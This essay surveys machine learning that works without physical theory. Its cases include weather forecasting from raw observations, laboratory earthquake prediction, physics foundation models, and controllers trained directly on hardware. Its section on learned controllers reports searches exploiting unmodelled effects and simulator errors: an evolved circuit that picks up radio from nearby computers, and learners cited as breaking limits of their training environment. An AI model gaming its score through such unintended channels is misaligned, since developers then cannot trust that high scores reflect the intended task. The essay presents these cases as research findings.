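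The system produced detailed and largely correct maps of high-altitude wind over the Pacific, where there are few direct measurements. It had apparently learned how radiation measured by satellites relates to wind in places with both kinds of data, and applied that relation elsewhere. In October 2022 it forecast, ten days ahead, the microwave signature of rapidly spreading Arctic sea ice, though no one had given it a model of freezing.

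GraphDOP's forecast of Hurricane Ian in September 2022 got the storm's path and falling pressure about right, but the predicted storm moved too slowly. Because it lingered over the water west of Florida, the forecast also showed bigger waves there, which outlasted the wind by a couple of days. The wave forecast was wrong, but it was consistent with the wind forecast, which was also wrong. This is only one storm, but it suggests that GraphDOP had learned a relation between wind and waves that held even when its forecast differed from what happened.

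The system still relied on some physics. Its developers removed gross errors from certain observations by comparing them with a reanalysis, and they chose instruments they knew carried information about large-scale weather. In a presentation, ECMWF (2025) set the stricter aim of using no physical equations to prepare or check the data, train the model or make forecasts, though the choice of instruments would still depend on a century of meteorology.

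The approach has spread since then. ECMWF has a second system, AIFS-DOP, which also trains on observations. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes using AIFS-DOP to reconstruct the full state of the atmosphere without traditional methods. *OCELOT* (2026) presents another direct forecaster and credits GraphDOP as an inspiration. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses raw observations to improve the resolution and performance of a global weather model. But *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, April 2026) still presented learning purely from observations as one of two complementary streams at ECMWF. The other starts from an analysis that relies on a physical model.

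### The sound of a laboratory fault

GraphDOP mostly recovered relations that meteorologists already knew, but a much smaller model found one that specialists had overlooked. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (2017), Bertrand Rouet-Leduc, Claudia Hulbert and colleagues used an apparatus that imitates a geological fault. A machine pushes a block at constant speed between two others, with a layer of granular material on each side to stand in for the crushed rock in a fault. The block sticks while stress builds, then slips suddenly, and the cycle repeats. A sensor records the sound throughout.

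Researchers had long known that small, sharp cracking sounds become more frequent shortly before a slip. They had taken the faint continuous signal between these sounds for noise. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues cut the recording into short windows and calculated about 100 statistics for each, such as the variance and measures of extreme values. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to use a single window to estimate the time until the next slip. The model did not receive the time since the last slip, so it could not count down to the next one.

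On later slips not in its training data, the model reached an R² of 0.89, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A forecast based on the average interval between slips scored 0.3. The model was accurate throughout the cycle, even soon after a slip, when there were no cracking sounds to use as a signal.

The signal's variance, which measures how strongly it fluctuates, carried most of the information early in the cycle. Measures of extreme values became useful later, as the cracking began. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues inferred that the faint signal came from grains shifting and rubbing against one another as the blocks moved. In 2018 they found a simple equation relating the power of the sound to the friction on the fault. The model found the regularity first, and a physical account followed within about a year. That account was possible partly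 because people had chosen the model's statistics and could inspect them.

Ordinary mechanics explains why grains make a sound when they rub together, so the discovery did not require unknown physics. But nobody had realised that the sound indicates how close the fault is to slipping. The effect was unmodelled in the sense that no prediction method had included it.

Real faults are much harder. The laboratory sensor was centimetres from the fault, whereas a seismometer may be tens of kilometres away and also records traffic, wind and waves. The approach has transferred most successfully to the Cascadia subduction zone off western North America, where one plate slides under another in slow slip events that last for weeks and recur about every 14 months. In *Continuous chatter of the Cascadia subduction zone revealed by machine learning* (2019), Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and Paul Johnson estimated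 from seismic recordings how fast the ground was moving, and checked the estimates against satellite positioning. Again, the strength of a faint, continuous signal was informative. A year later, Hulbert and colleagues reported that seismic power rises exponentially as a slow slip approaches, much as it does in the laboratory.

These results do not provide a method for predicting damaging earthquakes. The laboratory fault slips every few seconds, and even slow slip at Cascadia has provided enough cycles for training and testing. The last great earthquake there was in 1700, before seismometers existed. A model without a theory needs repeated examples of the event it predicts, and for a single large fault those examples may take thousands of years to accumulate.

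### When the training data come from equations

Several groups have trained physics foundation models on simulations, which can supply almost any number of examples but bring theory in through the training data. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, used 1.8 terabytes of simulated flows, including shock waves, convection and fluids moving around obstacles. Their model receives four successive snapshots and no equations, so it has to infer which kind of physics applies.

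The model's typical error when predicting one step ahead was about a seventh of the next-best model's. It also beat its competitors on two kinds of flow absent from training, a supersonic flow past an obstacle and a turbulent layer that loses heat by radiation, but its errors were much larger than on familiar systems. Wiesner and colleagues say that no model they tested could replace a conventional solver.

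They also describe the model as learning physical principles from data alone, but the data came from programs that solve known equations. The designers also gave the network calculated rates of change for each quantity across space and time. The network predicts a rate of change, which a standard numerical method uses to compute the next state. When the designers left out the calculated inputs, errors on long forecasts rose almost tenfold. This design contains no particular law, but it builds in the assumption that differential equations are a good way to describe the world.

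A model that learned from equations may fail where the equations, or the conditions fed into them, are incomplete. Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, tested this on a heavy fluid resting on a lighter one. The boundary between them breaks into sinking and rising fingers, and the mixed layer thickens roughly as

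h = α A g t²

where t is time, g is gravity, and A is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. The number α sets the speed of growth. Most laboratory experiments give values of about 0.06 to 0.07, but idealised simulations give 0.02 to 0.03, and specialists have argued about the gap for decades.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took Walrus, a model already trained on simulations of many other flows, and trained it further on ten flat slices from one idealised simulation of this mixing. When given the first two frames of similar simulated slices, the model settled at an α of about 0.02, as expected. When given the first two frames of real experiments, it reached about 0.07 in the later stage of mixing, with the same weights and although it had not been trained on any experimental data. Two frames contain no earlier cycle to copy, so the model must have learned something about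 how the growth depends on the starting state.

The likely explanation is the shape of the boundary at the start. An idealised simulation begins with short ripples, which must merge before large fingers can form. In the laboratory, sliding out the barrier between the fluids leaves broad waves that grow quickly from the beginning. Earlier experiments and simulations had pointed to this cause. Walrus adds independent support, although its results can't rule out a contribution from other differences, such as how fast the fluids diffuse into each other.

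The experimental data were limited to six flat slices, all from the sliding-barrier apparatus. The model matched the late growth rate but not the early motion, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not claim that it reproduced the flow point by point. In a separate test, a version trained on three-dimensional simulations forecast a flow in which layers of different density resist mixing, a condition it had not seen in training. It correctly predicted that the mixed layer would grow more slowly, but underestimated the slowdown.

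The model's early errors came from the removal of the barrier, which causes movements and vibrations that nobody has fully specified in a simulation. Further training on just two experimental slices considerably reduced these errors on three slices not used in training. The model had learned about mixing mostly from simulation, but it learned the barrier's effect from the recordings, without anyone having to describe it.

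## Why can a learned controller exploit effects nobody has modelled?

A forecasting model can only predict what an unmodelled effect will do, such as the disturbance from the sliding barrier. A controller can also use the effect to raise its score. The argument that this will happen rests on five conditions:

1. The score depends on the real device and not on an engineer's model of it.
2. The search for better settings uses nothing except the score.
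3. Some effect that the engineer's model leaves out changes the score.
4. The search can reach settings that make use of this effect.
5. There are enough trials for the difference in score to stand out from chance.

If all five hold, the search will tend to keep settings that use the effect, whether or not anyone knows the effect exists. But it may settle on some other good setting first.

### Learning from the score alone

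Suppose a machine has one dial that sets its speed, u. Its true output is 10 − (u − 3)², so the best setting is 3. The engineer's model doesn't account for the lubricant thinning as the machine warms up, and puts the best setting at 2.

A trial at a setting of 2 scores 9, and a trial at 2.5 scores 9.75. A search that keeps the better of two settings therefore moves to 2.5 and then to 3, which scores 10. If it then tries 3.5, the score falls to 9.75 and the search returns to 3. The program finds this setting without representing the lubricant or its temperature.

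Many reinforcement-learning programs use a more systematic version of this search, called a policy gradient. The controller chooses its actions partly at random, with probabilities that depend on a set of adjustable numbers θ. After each batch of runs, the program changes θ to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. With hₜ, aₜ and oₜ₊₁ again standing for the history, the next action and the next observation (which here includes any reward), the probability of a whole run τ is

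p_θ(τ) = p(o₀) · Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

where Π means that the terms for all the time steps are multiplied together. The factor π_θ is the controller, and the last factor is the environment's transition probability, which contains all the physics.

Let R(τ) be the total reward in a run and J(θ) its average over many runs. The program needs the gradient ∇J, which gives the direction in which to change θ. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

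∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ)]

where E is an average over runs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log p(o₀) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle term contains θ. The other two have a derivative of zero and drop out, which leaves

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)]

The program can estimate this from the rewards it received and its own action probabilities. It doesn't need the transition probabilities, which are the world model in Zhu's sense. The physics still affects the estimate, because the averaged runs come from the real machine. Any effect that changes the readings or the rewards therefore changes the estimate.

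Suppose the controller on the one-dial machine draws u from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The gradient of log π with respect to the mean is then (u − 2)/0.25. Trials at 1.5 and 2.5 score 7.75 and 9.75, and multiplying each score by its gradient gives −15.5 and 19.5. Their average is 2, which equals the slope of the true output curve at u = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves to 2.2. The engineer's model has a slope of zero at 2, so following it would leave the mean unchanged.

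Real scores also vary by chance. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs about 15 trials at each of the settings 2 and 2.5 for the difference of 0.75 to be twice its standard error. An effect a tenth as large requires about 100 times as many trials, so a learner may be unable to use a weak effect even when it is present in every run.

### A chip that tells two tones apart

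The best-known experiment of this kind used a computer chip. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set out to produce a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a wave with a period of 1 millisecond from one with a period of 0.1 milliseconds. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and he used a 10-by-10 corner of it. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to distinguish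 the waves using only cells that respond in a few billionths of a second, which many people thought was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits configured the corner. Thompson searched for a good string with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip and scored the result. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, the algorithm chose parents with a preference for high scores, usually spliced two together, and then flipped an average of 2.7 random bits per string. Like a policy gradient, this method needs only scores and no model of the device, though it uses no gradient.

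For each score, the chip received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the circuit's average output voltage during one tone and during the other, so it gave credit for very small improvements. Thompson's earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, had failed. The fourth condition in the argument can therefore depend on how people design the score, even if a good setting exists.

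None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all, and the best of them produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, although the waveforms looked very strange. At generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 trials of five seconds each, or roughly two weeks of continuous testing.

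The strange waveforms come from ordinary transistor behaviour. A logic gate is made of transistors that amplify strongly, and digital designers follow rules that keep its output fully high or fully low nearly all the time. Thompson's score did not reward circuits for following these rules, so the search could produce circuits that used the voltages in between and the exact timing of each cell.

### What the disconnected cells did

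To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random and fixed its output at 0 or 1. If the circuit's score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another. For some cells, the effect of fixing each one was too small for the program to detect, although fixing all of them together clearly made the circuit worse. He checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that had to remain active.

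A few of those 32 cells had no connected path through which they could affect the circuit's output. When Thompson held the output of one of these cells in the top-left corner constant, the effect was small, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance. Signals between other cells passed through this cell, but the output that Thompson held constant was not connected to anything.

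The experiment therefore showed that some cells influenced others by a route outside the normal wiring, but it did not identify that route. Thompson suggested that it might have been the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components.

According to Damn Interesting's popular account, *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the chip used 37 cells, disabling any one of five disconnected cells destroyed its ability to tell the tones apart, and magnetic fields were the most likely explanation. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells, reports that only one of the disconnected cells caused serious damage when disabled, and does not favour magnetism over the power supply as the explanation. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, refer to later analysis that traced the circuit's timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance (the small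 amount of charge that any pair of nearby conductors can store).

The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had been at about 31°C during the experiment, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. At 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly rose to 5 volts. So the circuit still worked most of the time at both temperatures, but not perfectly.

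When Thompson loaded the same circuit onto a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Layzell (1998) writes in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that the circuit failed to work on another chip or another area of the same chip, but Thompson's figures show only a partial loss in the second area. Performance did get worse in later tests on a different chip of the same type.

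Thompson regarded this dependence as the main obstacle to practical use. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then lose points on the others. The search could still use physical effects that the designers had not modelled, as long as all the chips shared them.

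*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a replication of the experiment on a newer type of chip. The replication also produced a circuit that distinguishes between tones, so the original result was not an accident of a single chip. The new set-up can test different arrangements more than 130 times as fast as previous approaches.

### Borrowing a signal from the room

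In Thompson's experiment the unmodelled effects were inside the chip, but Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, found that a circuit could use other equipment in the laboratory. He built a board with electronic switches that let a computer connect transistors and other components in almost any arrangement. He could measure most of the circuit, unlike the inside of an FPGA.

The goal of one experiment was to make a circuit of ten transistors oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten of the 20 runs came within 1 per cent of that frequency. Replacing the transistors in these circuits with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulated circuit that included the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate.

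Some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell report that these circuits produced weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial, connected to an open switch that allowed almost no current to leak away. When somebody held a hand near such a circuit, its output voltage rose.

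This worked because of how the circuits were scored. A random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate by chance, and when Layzell first tried rewarding only oscillation, he got none. He therefore rewarded strong output even when it was just noise. This got the search started, but it also rewarded any circuit that amplified a signal from elsewhere. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the radio signal was steady enough to score well. A longer test would probably have shown that the circuits were poor oscillators.

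Other circuits depended on the measuring equipment or the power supply. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it to ground. When Layzell simulated the oscilloscope as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked too, which confirmed the explanation.

Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. But if the computer loaded the same circuit again, setting the switches in the original order, it worked with the iron on or off. Bird and Layzell think the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, which the small electrical disturbance from the iron had presumably upset.

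They regard the radio as a new sensor, since nobody had chosen radio waves as an input. They say only one earlier device had acquired a sensor in a similar way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths of strongest current. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which let the threads grow further. He trained the dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one in about half a day.

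Bird and Layzell argue that such a sensor could not appear in a simulation, because the programmer has to specify in advance how every stimulus affects every component. Their argument is strong for radio waves that nobody put into the program, but weaker for effects that follow from equations the programmer included without working out their consequences.

### Computing with a liquid crystal display

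Components such as transistors are made to behave predictably, so a search may find little in them to exploit. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe trying a less orderly material. They removed the glass panel from an ordinary liquid crystal display and placed it on a board with 64 contacts. A genetic algorithm chose which contacts received the input, which supplied the output, which were grounded and which received one of five fixed voltages.

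The task was again to tell two tones apart, this time 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Each run had 40 candidates per generation and at most 100 generations, and took less than two hours. Some runs failed. The output of the best published result was unstable, but it was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other.

When the experimenters loaded a successful arrangement onto the board again, it failed, but the behaviour came back after the population evolved for another two or three generations. So the score depended on something other than the recorded settings, perhaps the state earlier trials had left the equipment in. Harding and colleagues assume the panel was acting as a network of resistors and capacitors, but say more work is needed to show that the liquid crystal was responsible at all.

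Harding and Miller (2005), in *Evolution In Materio*, later used liquid crystal to steer a robot around obstacles to a destination. This task is harder, but success at it does not show which property of the material the search used. The evidence for exploitation is better for the radio, because Bird and Layzell could identify the aerial and the source of the signal. In the liquid crystal work, even the active component is uncertain.

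None of these experiments revealed new physics. Stray capacitance, radio reception and disturbances in the mains supply were all familiar to electrical engineers. The designers had left them out of their models, or had tried to keep them out of the circuit. Where the mechanism is still unknown, as with the disconnected cells, several ordinary explanations remain possible.

### When the score comes from a simulator

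The first condition in the argument often fails, because engineers train many controllers in simulation, where trials are inexpensive and a fall does no damage. Radio waves in the laboratory then cannot affect the score, but errors in the simulator can. The search cannot distinguish these errors from real effects.

The frictionless spring shows how such an error can arise. A simple simulator advances the weight in small time steps of length Δ:

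x(t + Δ) = x(t) + Δ·v(t)

v(t + Δ) = v(t) − Δ·ω²·x(t)

Here x is position, v is velocity, and ω is 2π for a spring that completes one cycle a second. The equations of motion behind these steps are correct, but each step treats the velocity and the force as constant when both are changing. Each step therefore multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + ω²Δ². With steps of a hundredth of a second, the energy grows by 48 per cent in each simulated second.

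A simulated robot with springy legs could gain energy from nothing in the same way. If its reward were the height of its jump, it might learn to bounce on the spot for a while before jumping. On a real robot, friction would take energy out of each bounce, so bouncing first would make the jump worse. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked, warned in 1994 that such creatures would exploit any error that let energy leak into the simulation.

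Engineers can reduce this error with smaller steps or a better numerical method, but other errors will remain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, including learners that broke what their developers had believed to be firm limits of the training environment. Such anecdotes show that surprising behaviour occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often, since nobody collects the runs in which nothing surprising occurred.

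A simulator can also mislead a search by treating every copy of a component as identical. Layzell's example is a common transistor, the BC109. Most simulators use a current gain of 350 for it, but the gain of real ones ranges from 200 to 800. If an engineer knew the exact gain, an amplifier would need only two external resistors. Engineers normally use about four times as many external components so that the amplifier works with any BC109 whose gain is above a minimum. Nothing in the simulator favours adding these parts, because every simulated BC109 has the same gain, so the circuit that the search finds is likely to fail when somebody builds it.

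One remedy is to simulate only part of the system. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, evolved circuits on a real chip of 256 configurable transistors but connected the chip to a simulated robot. The search could exploit the physics of the chip, where the final circuit would run. The simulator based the behaviour of the wheels and distance sensors on responses measured on the real robot, and added random noise at measured levels. A circuit that relied on the simulated robot behaving identically each time would have scored badly.

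The circuits then controlled the real robot with no apparent loss of performance, including in tasks where it had to find a visual target. Garvie and colleagues also evolved circuits that worked in several areas of the chip, which addressed the problem Thompson had when he moved his circuit. In both cases, the search still selected circuits only by their scores, but the experimenters had changed which circuits could score well.

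### The cost of doing without a model

Even when an unmodelled effect is available, a search may need too many trials to find it. Thompson could run 250,000 trials because each took five seconds and none could damage the chip. Far fewer trials are practical with a robot that can fall over or a chemical plant that takes a day to respond.

A learner can use its data more efficiently if it fits a model first. Suppose the machine with one dial has no noise and the program assumes that the output curve is a parabola. Three trials, at 1.5, 2 and 2.5, are then enough to calculate that the best setting is 3. The policy gradient with a step size of 0.1 closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each update, so with two trials per update it needs 22 trials to come within 0.1 of the best setting. A step size of 0.5 would reach the best setting in one update, but choosing it would require knowing how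 sharply the curve bends.

Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht analysed this difference mathematically in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019). The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control engineering. The state of the system, a list of numbers x, changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + noise

where u is the list of control inputs, and A and B are tables of fixed numbers. The controller has to keep a cost low, and the cost is a sum of squared terms in x and u. The model-based method estimates A and B from data and then calculates the best controller as if the estimates were exact. The model-free method adjusts the controller by policy gradient and never estimates A or B.

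Tu and Recht first considered the simpler task of predicting how well a given controller will perform. With large amounts of data, the model-based method needed fewer samples than a standard form of temporal-difference learning to reach the same accuracy, by a factor that could be at least the number of state variables. They then compared the two ways of finding a good controller on a simple family of these problems. The policy gradient needed more samples than the model-based method, by several factors of the number of state variables and inputs. The gap remained when they added common techniques for reducing the noise in the policy gradient's estimates.

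The result is a proof about particular methods and problems, so it doesn't settle which approach is better for a walking robot. The model-based method also has an important advantage here, because it correctly assumes that the system is linear. Neither method starts with a theory of the system in the sense used here. The numbers in A and B describe how the state changes, but not why.

If the assumed form is wrong, more data may not help. Suppose the engineer of the machine with one dial insists that the output must be c − (u − 2)², and uses the trials only to estimate c. The estimate of c will improve, but the recommended setting will still be 2 after a million trials. The policy gradient learns less from each trial, but it can move away from 2 because it makes no assumption about where the peak is.

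## How well do learned controllers work on real machines?

Few machines can be tested as freely as Thompson's chip. A glider can crash, and an experimental fusion reactor may run for only a few seconds at a time. Engineers therefore have to choose whether to train a controller on the machine itself, in a simulator, or on a model fitted to the machine's past readings. This choice determines which physical effects the controller can learn to use.

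The comparison matters as well. Random actions are easy to beat, but a controller that specialists have refined for years is not.

### A glider in rising air

When the sun heats the ground, air rises in columns called thermals, and birds and glider pilots circle in them to gain height. Thermals are turbulent and usually invisible, and they drift or break up within minutes. In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues (2018) trained a glider with a two-metre wingspan to climb in thermals.

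A program used readings from the glider's GPS receiver, compass, barometer, airspeed sensor and motion sensors to calculate two cues. One was the vertical wind acceleration, which is how quickly the upward wind strengthens or weakens along the flight path. The other was the difference in upward wind between the two wings, which tends to roll the glider. Both cues came from *Learning to soar in turbulent environments* (Reddy, Celani and colleagues, 2016), a study of simulated gliders in which adding other cues, such as temperature, had helped only a little.

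The program classed each cue as high, neutral or low. With five possible bank angles, this gave 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 situations. In each one the glider could bank 15 degrees further left or right, or keep its current angle. Training took 15 days. On 12 of them the glider acted at random, and on the other three it favoured the actions that had worked best so far.

From the pooled records, the program estimated T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the average reward R(s, a). It then solved

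Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.8 · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over every next situation s′ and the maximum over every next action a′. Q is the long-run value of an action, and the factor 0.8 makes later rewards count for less. The final strategy always takes the action with the highest Q. Reddy and colleagues call their approach model-free because it uses no model of the atmosphere. But T is itself a small world model, which predicts how the cues will change without giving any reason.

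Rewarding the glider for finding fast upward wind did not work, possibly because large eddies keep the wind speed similar for minutes, so the speed depends little on the latest turn. The group instead rewarded the next vertical wind acceleration, having shown mathematically that this leads to the same best strategy. As with Thompson's circuits, the search succeeded only after people had found a suitable score.

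In each test, the glider flew to a fixed point 250 metres above the ground and then either followed the learned strategy or turned at random for three minutes. The median climb rate was 0.35 metres a second higher in the 49 trials with the strategy than in the 37 with random turns, a difference of 63 metres of height over three minutes. The group's statistical test compared every trial of one kind with every trial of the other, and the result implies that the strategy did better in about three-quarters of the pairs.

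The glider clearly learned something useful, but the random turns it was compared with are a weak baseline. The trials did not include a human pilot or any earlier program that steers by estimating the centre of a thermal. When the lift on both wings is equal, the learned strategy resembles glider pilots' rule of banking less as the climb improves and more as it weakens.

Massimo Vergassola, a member of the group, says in Inquirer Technology's *Self-flying glider 'learns' to soar like a bird* that the glider "had no prior knowledge about atmospheric physics or aerodynamics". This is true of the 45-row strategy, but the rest of the system relied on knowledge of aerodynamics. To calculate the cues, the group had to model how the glider pitches in a turn and subtract four aerodynamic effects that also make it roll. They left only the behaviour of the air to be learned.

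### Cold atoms and jagged settings

A magneto-optical trap cools atoms with lasers and holds them in a cloud with the help of a magnetic field. Physicists understand how light acts on a single atom, but the interactions in a dense cloud are too complex to calculate, and calculations also omit the flaws of the particular apparatus. In *Multiparameter optimisation of a magneto-optical trap using deep learning*, Tranter, Slatyer and colleagues (2018) tuned a trap by experiment instead.

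The researchers wanted the highest possible optical depth, a measure of how strongly the cloud of atoms absorbs light. At the colour the atoms absorb most, a cloud with optical depth D lets through a fraction e^(−D) of the light, which is only about one part in 22,000 at a depth of 10. Their clouds had depths in the hundreds, so they measured with light of a slightly different colour, which the atoms absorb less.

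Tranter and colleagues compressed the cloud over 21 milliseconds just before each measurement. A program chose the frequencies of two lasers and the strength of the magnetic field for each millisecond, so it had 63 numbers to tune.

After 126 initial trials, three small neural networks learned to predict the score from the settings. The program found the settings with the best predicted score from each network, tried them on the atoms, added the results to the data and retrained the networks. A separate search supplied every fourth trial, so that the data also included settings the program would not have picked using the networks. A trial took about ten seconds, so the 703 trials would have taken about two hours.

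The program's best sequence reached an optical depth of about 970, compared with about 530 for the best human-designed one. The human sequence changed the settings smoothly, while the program's jumped between the extremes of the permitted range, which Tranter and colleagues say seemed to "defy physical intuition". They speculated that the jumps might briefly release atoms and catch them again, but did not establish a mechanism.

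The gain of about 80 per cent is large, and it lasted as the apparatus drifted from day to day. The jagged shape of the sequence is weaker evidence of unfamiliar physics. If a setting hardly affects the score during a particular millisecond, the search can leave it at an arbitrary value, so some of the jumps may do nothing. Smoothing one stretch of the sequence at a time and measuring how far the score falls would show which jumps matter. Later searches also ended at different sequences that scored within a few per cent of the best.

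A dense cloud can bend light like a lens, so the search might have improved its score by finding a cloud that sent light past the detector instead of absorbing it. Tranter and colleagues used large focusing optics to prevent this. Layzell's oscillator experiment had no such protection against radio signals.

The program set the whole sequence in advance, so it could not adjust to new readings along the way. Reinschmidt, Fortágh and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Ultracold Atom Experiments*, trained a controller that could. They trained it in simulation to run a magneto-optical trap, then transferred it to the real experiment. The tuning method has also spread. *Bose-Einstein condensation by polarization gradient laser cooling* (2023) describes tuning 27 settings with networks of the same size. In *Machine-Learning Optimization and Characterization of a High-Optical-Depth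 Two-Color Nanofiber Trap* (2026), physicists began with only 50 measurements and sometimes tuned just the few settings that mattered most.

### Tuning a quantum processor

Quantum computers need constant adjustment because small changes in temperature or materials alter how their qubits, the basic units of quantum information, respond to control signals. Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly for signs of error. It works only if physical errors are rare enough, so engineers periodically stop the computer to recalibrate it. They use a physical model to design separate experiments, and use each experiment to set a few of the controls.

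In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Sivak, Morvan and colleagues (2025) trained a program on Google's Willow processor, giving it a higher reward when the error-correction checks detected fewer errors. The program used a policy gradient, as on the machine with one dial, but adjusted more than a thousand settings at once.

Each check involved only a small part of the circuit and depended on about 302 settings on average. A setting affected about 18 checks, so the program could ignore the rest when it adjusted that setting. With a thousand settings and only one overall score, it would have been very hard to tell which changes had helped.

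The real aim was to reduce errors in the logical qubit, but these are too rare to measure quickly. According to a simple model, small changes in the logical error rate ε and the detection rate C obey

change in log ε = ((d + 1)/2) · change in log C

where d is the code's distance, a measure of how much error it can tolerate. For d = 5, detecting 1 per cent fewer errors should mean about 3 per cent fewer logical errors. Sivak and colleagues made small random changes to the settings and found that the processor followed this relation fairly well.

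They began with a processor that had already undergone conventional calibration and extensive expert tuning. Reinforcement learning then lowered the logical error rate by about another 20 per cent, in five runs on each of two codes. On a larger code, the rate reached about one error in 1,300 cycles. In another test, the group deliberately made some settings drift. Compared with fixed settings, the learner reduced logical errors by 24 per cent and made the error rate 2.4 times as stable. When the group also adjusted the program that interprets the checks, the error rate became 3.5 times as stable.

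Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that learning on hardware can improve on a detailed physical model. The learner removed errors that the model and the experts had left. Sivak and colleagues write that such errors could come from approximations in the standard models or from "yet unknown device physics", but their experiment does not distinguish between these. Some of the gain may have come from tracking ordinary drift. The result also comes from Google itself, and the code is proprietary, although the group published its data and a mathematical description of the method.

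The learner has to try some settings that turn out to be worse. This did little harm in the experiment, which ran a short program over and over, but in one long computation each bad setting could add errors. In simulations of that case, the benefit of learning outweighed the errors it added when a full cycle of drift took more than about 150 rounds of learning. The learner could not correct for faster disturbances, such as the effects of a high-energy particle striking the chip.

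### Avoiding instabilities in a fusion plasma

Fusion researchers can't let a controller try thousands of bad actions on a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. High pressure favours fusion but can cause a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break and reconnect. This often leads to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage a large reactor. Physicists have equations for the instability, but solving them takes far too long to help during an experiment.

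In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained their controller on a neural network fitted to past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network predicted the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller took in five 33-point profiles of the plasma: electron density, electron temperature, rotation, pressure, and a measure of how the magnetic field lines twist. The controller set the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape.

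Let β be the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k a chosen limit. The reward was

β if T is below k, and k − T otherwise

With the limit k set at 0.5, a pressure of 2.0 and a likelihood of 0.49 give a reward of 2.0. Raising the pressure to 2.2 and the likelihood to 0.60 lowers the reward to −0.1. The controller therefore learned to prioritize keeping the likelihood below k over raising the pressure.

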